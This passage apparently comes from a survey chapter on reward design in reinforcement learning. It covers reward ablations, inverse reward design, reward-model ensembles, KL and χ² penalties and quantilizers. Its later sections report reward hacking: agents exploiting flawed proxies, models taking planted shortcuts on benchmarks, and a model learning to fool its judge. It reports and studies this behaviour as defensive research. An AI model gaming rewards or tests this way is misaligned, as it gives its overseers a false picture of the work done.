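These results suggest that comparing a simple reward with a rich one by training requires more than one algorithm, because the reward that does better with DDQN may do worse with A2C. A designer who will only ever use one algorithm can test with that one alone, but should then claim only that the reward is better for that algorithm.

Each reward function also needs its own hyperparameter tuning, with the same number of attempts. Designers often adjust a rich reward for weeks with one learning rate and one gamma, then test a simple reward with the same settings, which gives the rich reward an unfair advantage. The driving survey describes the same bias in comparisons between algorithms, which favour the algorithm the designer used while adjusting the reward.

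Results also vary with the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run. Suppose success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With five seeds for each reward, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 6 points, so a lead of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points takes about 32 seeds for each reward. If a language model writes the rewards, the designer should also test several rewards from each method, since Wang and colleagues found far more variation between rewards than between agents trained on the same reward.

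The test should include environments that differ from the one used for tuning, such as Booth and colleagues' layouts with food and water in opposite corners. Making actions less reliable can be just as revealing, as Gleave and colleagues' cliff example shows.

If the rich reward performs better, the designer does not know which of its terms helped. Removing one term at a time and retraining shows this only partly. If two terms overlap, such as penalties for collisions and repair costs, removing either one may change nothing even though removing both would lower performance. Five terms have five single removals but 32 possible combinations, so testing at least the main term alone is also worthwhile.

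Comparing two rewards across three algorithms, eight settings and ten seeds requires 480 training runs, which is feasible in a grid world but not for a large language model. Checks that need no training are therefore most useful where each run takes the most compute.

### Removing terms from language-model rewards

Developers of language models usually test a rich reward on a much smaller scale, by removing terms. In *ReFIne* (2025), one training run took about two days, so the researchers tested removing terms only on their smallest model, which had 1.7 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to larger models, just as Li and colleagues' weights did not carry over from one model size to another.

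*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) tested a reward that combines the correctness of the answer with two terms about the reasoning, one for covering the evidence and one for connecting it to the explanation in the right direction. On the first of two models, average accuracy was 52.1% with the full reward, compared with 50.3% and 50.2% when one or the other reasoning term was removed. On the second, the figures were 54.1%, 51.1% and 50.7%. The gaps are small, but they appear on both models, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

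Whether a reward term looks useful can depend on the benchmark. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) removed five terms, one at a time, from a reward for using software tools. Without the term for giving tools the right inputs, the model's score fell by 4.2 points on one benchmark but rose on another, because the model went back to calling tools aggressively.

In some cases the rule for combining terms mattered more than their weights. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a judge that can look things up before choosing between answers. Without a reward for using its tools, the judge stopped searching and guessed. Doubling the weight of that reward made little difference, but removing the gate, so that the judge received the reward even when its judgment was wrong, led to reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also found that training went worse without a gate. When the researchers removed the auxiliary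 terms and scored only the final answer, the model began calling its tools repeatedly, and they stopped the run at about step 600. A simple reward can therefore fail in training even when it measures the right thing.

Many such tests are too small to detect the effects they are meant to measure. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) removed terms from a reward that guides a model while it answers but is not used to train it. Accuracy was 73% with the full reward, 73% with the outcome term alone, and between 71% and 75% with one term missing. The test used only 100 questions, so each figure is uncertain by almost 9 percentage points either way. Measuring each one to within 2 points would take about 1,900 questions.

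## Training on a reward that contains errors

Even after a careful comparison of two candidate rewards, the better one probably still contains errors. A designer who notices them in time can keep updating the proxy reward, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest. Most other remedies address errors that nobody has found yet. Some change how the agent interprets the reward, and others limit how hard it optimizes.

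### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers test a reward in a few environments, so the reward is good evidence only about how the agent should behave there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot whose designer expects only dirt paths and grass, and so rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The designer never thought of lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava.

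In inverse reward design, the robot works out which true rewards could have led the designer to write this proxy. The method assumes that a designer writes a proxy with weights w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)]).

Here w* is the list of weights in the true reward and M is the training environment. The robot takes path ξ in M when it follows the proxy, and φ(ξ) lists the path's features, such as the number of grass cells. The expectation is therefore the true return of the behaviour the proxy produces in training. Designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour there, and β measures how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate true reward a probability proportional to its prior probability times the probability that the designer would have written this proxy if that candidate were true.

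Suppose the training map has a dirt route and a grass route to the target. The designer's preferred route has a true return of 1, the other has 0, and β is 2. A designer who prefers dirt has a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, of writing a proxy that leads the robot along the dirt. For a designer who prefers grass, the probability is 0.12. If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, a robot that receives such a proxy assigns a probability of 0.88 to the designer preferring dirt. If lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10, the proxy would tell the robot nothing about which value is right, because the training map has no lava and all three values make the proxy equally likely.

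The robot must still act under this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut through lava has a return of 1 plus the value of lava, and a detour has a return of 0.8. The shortcut's return averages 1 over the three values, so a robot that maximizes average return drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot maximize its return under the worst candidate. The shortcut then has a return of −9, so the robot takes the detour. The same caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

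Worst-case planning also needs a common reference point for comparing candidate reward functions. Adding 5 to every path's return under one candidate doesn't change how that candidate ranks the paths, but it can change which candidate is the worst. The robot's average behaviour in training worked best of the reference points the researchers tried.

In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the proxy reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and saw each cell only as 50 raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier trained on the known terrains. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots. Inference was harder for inverse reward design because it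 had to use a reward based on the raw readings to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels.

The calculation requires solving many planning problems, which is slow in complex environments. It also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer choose between candidate rewards.

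### Writing a simple reward for each environment

The same kind of inference can make rewards easier to write. A designer who tunes one reward for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, instead have the designer write a separate reward for each environment. If the designer writes θ̃₁ to θ̃ₙ for environments M₁ to Mₙ, the probability of a common true reward θ is

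P(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃ₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(θ̃ₙ | θ, Mₙ).

Each factor after the prior P(θ) has the same form as in inverse reward design.

Averaging the designer's rewards across environments could give the wrong answer. Suppose the designer assigns 0 to dirt and −1 to grass in one environment, and 0 to grass and −1 to lava in another. If terrain missing from an environment counts as 0, the averages are 0 for dirt and −0.5 for both grass and lava. But the behaviour in the first environment shows that dirt is better than grass, and the behaviour in the second shows that grass is better than lava, so a reward consistent with both must rank lava last.

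Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people who set rewards for five grid worlds and 60 people who set them for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one joint reward. The separate rewards also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and participants rated the process 84.6% higher for ease of use. When the researchers applied the inference to the joint rewards too, regret was still higher than with separate rewards, so dividing the task itself helped.

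Follow-up studies in grid worlds found smaller gains, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-offs were trivial with either method, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the joint task. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. All participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, whereas a real designer has to decide what good behaviour looks like.

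### Training several reward models

When the reward is a trained model, a designer can estimate its uncertainty by training several models and comparing their scores. In this example, five reward models score three answers.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
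| Fools one model | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Fools every model | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0 |

If only the first two answers were available, the mean would select the bad one and the three more cautious rules would select the sound one. But every rule ranks the third answer highest, because the models' scores for it agree and so give no sign of uncertainty.

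Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles like this using five language models that differed only in their pretraining random seed. They trained each one five times on the same human judgments, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but as a language model was trained on one of them, they disagreed more and more about its answers. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed most.

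Each reward model can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt, which would make the median or minimum across models meaningless. To make the scores comparable before combining them, the researchers added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

On a summarization task, a larger reward model compared summaries selected by best-of-n sampling with ordinary samples. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used for selection. When the scores of five models were averaged, it won 87.3% of the time if the models shared a pretraining run and 90% if they did not. The rule for combining the scores mattered little, and the mean usually did about as well as any other. However, pretraining five models is expensive. The larger reward model had also learned from the same data as the ensemble, and a separate language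 model that had not seen this data found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five errors that persisted even in ensembles of reward models with different pretraining. On a helpfulness task, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied much more from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led models to leave out numbers. The researchers suggest that reward models often make the same mistakes on answers far from their training data.

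Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that training on the average of n reward models approaches the result of training on the expected reward of the process that produced them, with a difference that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models are independent draws from that process and that their scores are bounded. For example, if the models' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to about 0.45. An error of 1 that all the models share stays at 1 however many are averaged. Rubric Dropout, which varies the criteria from step to step, also cannot remove an error that all the criteria share.

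### Stopping before the reward fails

If the designer cannot remove an error, limiting optimization may keep the agent from exploiting it. The simplest way is to stop training early. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), predicts that the reference score peaks at

d = e^(α/β − 1).

For any α and β, stopping at k times this distance keeps a fraction k(1 − log k) of the peak improvement, where log is the natural logarithm. Stopping at half the distance keeps 85% of the improvement, stopping at twice the distance keeps 61%, and by about 2.7 times the distance none is left. If this formula holds, stopping too early by a given factor loses less of the improvement than stopping too late by the same factor.

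The proxy reward keeps rising after true performance peaks, so the designer needs a trustworthy measure of performance to find the peak. A reference judge can also fail, as when Liu and colleagues' models learned to fool theirs. Stopping early also leaves the error in the reward, so longer training later can still expose it.

### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The new policy π then maximizes

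E[r(x, y)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x, y) is the proxy reward for answer y to prompt x and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty therefore doesn't forbid any answer that the starting policy could give. It lets a high reward outweigh a low starting probability, and a smaller λ makes this easier.

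The earlier example of a rare trick shows the effect. Careful answers have a true reward of 0.8, hasty answers 0.5 and the trick 0. The learned reward is correct for careful and hasty answers but gives the trick 1.

| λ | Careful | Hasty | Trick | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49.99% | 50% | 0.01% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 57.4% | 42.6% | 0.01% | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.78 |
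| 0.05 | 98.7% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 18.5% | less than 0.1% | 81.5% | 0.15 |

A strong penalty prevents most of the possible improvement. Weakening it helps until λ is about 0.05, and then the trick abruptly dominates. This happens because, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive in general form, an error in the reward multiplies an answer's weight by e^(error/λ), so halving λ squares this factor.

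Their results also suggest a way to choose λ before training. The designer samples answers from the starting model, scores them with both the proxy and a reference judge, and weights each answer by e^(r/λ). The weighted average of the judge's scores estimates how good the trained model would be. In their experiments, the related estimate of the gain in the training reward usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, though small values of λ needed more. A serious weakness of this method is that it can miss rare errors. If a trick appears in 0.01% of the starting model's answers, a thousand samples would miss it about nine times out of ten.

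In practice, the penalty reduces reward by more than the formula implies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared training methods on summarization and on safe responses to harmful prompts. Three standard methods, including GRPO, gained substantially less reward than the theoretical maximum for the same KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling came close to the maximum, but at the largest divergences it needed almost 10,000 answers to each prompt.

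### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

In tasks with many steps, small changes in an agent's actions can lead to very different situations. Suppose an agent walks left or right with equal probability, and training raises the probability of going right to 55%. The KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities is only 0.005 per step. But after 1,000 steps, the trained agent is on average 100 cells to the right of its starting point, while the untrained agent is usually within about 32 cells of it.

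Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose, in *Correlated Proxies*, to penalize changes in how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. Let μ be these frequencies for the new policy and μ₀ the frequencies for the reference policy. The χ² divergence is the average of μ/μ₀ − 1 over the combinations the new policy visits. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy, then

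(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) × [(proxy gain)/σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

The gains are improvements in average reward over the reference policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The agent should therefore maximize

proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − ρ²).

In the rare-trick example, the correlation between the learned and true rewards is 0.998, and λ is about 0.01. Always using the trick raises the proxy reward by 0.35 but makes the trick 10,000 times as common. The penalty is then about 1, so this policy scores worse than the starting policy. Always answering carefully raises the proxy reward by 0.15 and has a penalty of only 0.01. The χ² penalty works here because it rises much faster than the KL penalty as a behaviour becomes more common.

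Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward for each method at its best value of λ. Higher rewards are better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
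| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The chatbot gives one answer per prompt, so penalizing visited states is equivalent to penalizing actions, and only the choice between KL and χ² matters. In insulin dosing, training with the KL penalty on actions did not improve on the reference policy because repeatedly giving slightly smaller doses led to unhealthy glucose levels.

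These results are optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best λ for each method. A designer without the true reward would have to guess both λ and ρ. The method requires an extra network to estimate how unfamiliar each situation is. It can also reduce performance. In the pandemic simulation, the agent still performed far worse than one trained on the true reward. The theorem can rule out a loss when its lower bound is above zero, but it doesn't guarantee that any policy will reach such a bound. It also gives no useful bound for a policy that enters situations the reference policy never visits.

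### Choosing at random among the best

A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimization without a penalty. It ranks the starting policy's possible behaviours by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its starting probability. For behaviours in the top fraction,

π(y) = π₀(y)/q,

and for all others the probability is 0. No behaviour can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the starting policy's expected harm. This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

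When q is 0.5, the example agent gives careful answers 99.98% of the time and uses the trick 0.02% of the time, so its average true reward is almost 0.8. When q is 0.0001, it always uses the trick. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was before.

A quantilizer works well only if the starting policy is fairly safe and sometimes does what the designer wants. If the starting policy succeeds once in a million attempts, q must be about one in a million for the agent to succeed reliably, and the limit on harm becomes a million times weaker. The designer must also apply the method to whole plans rather than single steps, because choosing from the top tenth at each of ten steps could make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely.

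### When extreme errors are common

How well these limits work depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Very large errors almost never occur in a normal distribution but are much more common in a heavy-tailed one, where errors ten times as large might be only 100 times as rare. With heavy-tailed errors, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors, so the highest-scoring of a very large number of answers is about as good as an average one.

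Rare, very large reward errors can also make the KL penalty ineffective. An answer with starting probability p becomes more likely than ordinary answers once its extra reward exceeds roughly λ × log(1/p), where λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ at 1 and p at one in a million, that threshold is about 14. If errors of 1,000 occur with that probability, λ has to be above 72 to contain them. Errors of a million that occur once in a trillion answers would require a λ above 36,000. No fixed λ can contain errors of every size, and large values prevent the agent from learning much.

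The χ² bound fails for this distribution too, because the standard deviation of its errors is infinite. Capping the reward helps by limiting the size of the errors, but it also erases any real differences above the cap. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds because the quantilizer uses only the ranking, but a small q no longer improves performance much.

### More capable agents

The strength of the optimization also depends on the agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, abruptly in four of these cases.

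In one traffic simulation, networks were trained to maximize average speed, a proxy for a true reward that depended on commuting time. Small networks let the cars they controlled merge onto a motorway. Larger networks kept those cars waiting at the entrance so that the more numerous cars already on the motorway could go faster. The designer could not have predicted this change from the smaller networks' results.

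Other forms of capability had similar effects. In the Atari game, longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward. More precise control of the cars left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true one. With another Atari proxy, however, larger networks also earned a higher true reward. The researchers designed the flaws themselves, so the five cases out of nine do not show how often ordinary rewards fail this way.

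A newer experiment found the opposite effect of model size. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. With this reward, the share of responses that a stronger model classified as reward hacking fell from 42.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 33.2% with 4 billion, 19.1% with 8 billion and 18.3% with 32 billion. Even so, 54.9% of the largest model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning.

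When the reward also compared responses with reference answers, the rate of reward hacking fell to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest. Then adding a keyword-based check for visual evidence raised the smallest model's rate to 27.7%. This richer reward did worse because the added check was unreliable. The judge in these tests came from the same family as the trained models, and people did not check its verdicts at scale.

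The two studies' results may differ because capability helps an agent both to exploit a reward and to do the task properly. Pan and colleagues' small networks could not find some exploits. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, even the smallest model could learn to refuse, while larger models were probably better at answering. If so, the danger depends partly on whether exploiting the reward or doing the task properly is harder for the agent.

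### Harder tasks

Recent tests of language models support this. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as processing data and speeding up programs, in which they could take unintended shortcuts. A harder version made the honest solution more difficult but left the shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the harder one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model took a shortcut.

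| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

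The rate rose for every model, but the individual figures are less reliable than this pattern. Each model attempted ten instances of each type of task, with six scored steps in each. The benchmark reports a rate of 0.4% for one model on one type, which would be less than one case in 60 scored steps. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates may not apply to current models.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 share an architecture and pretraining data. R1-Zero, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning, took shortcuts far more often than V3, but their later training also differed in other ways.

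Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar pattern in three single-player puzzle games. They planted shortcuts that a program could detect and tested five newer models at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, the hacking rate rose with difficulty. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. When three models were tested with memory of earlier games, those that had taken a shortcut once almost always did so again.

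Across a wider set of 21 games and 12 models, average hacking rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 9.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.2% and GPT-5-Codex 23.3%. Each figure averages four types of shortcut, and a model's rates can differ widely between types. GPT-5.4's ranged from 0% to 28%. The researchers counted a series of three games as hacked if the model took a shortcut in any of them, so the figures are not comparable with Thaman's.

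Both benchmarks tested finished models rather than training them on the flawed scores. During training, a successful shortcut would earn reward and become more likely, so shortcut rates could rise further. Designers can start with easier tasks to make honest success more likely, and protect the scoring process to make shortcuts harder. When Thaman added such protections, the average shortcut rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models get better at finding subtler exploits.
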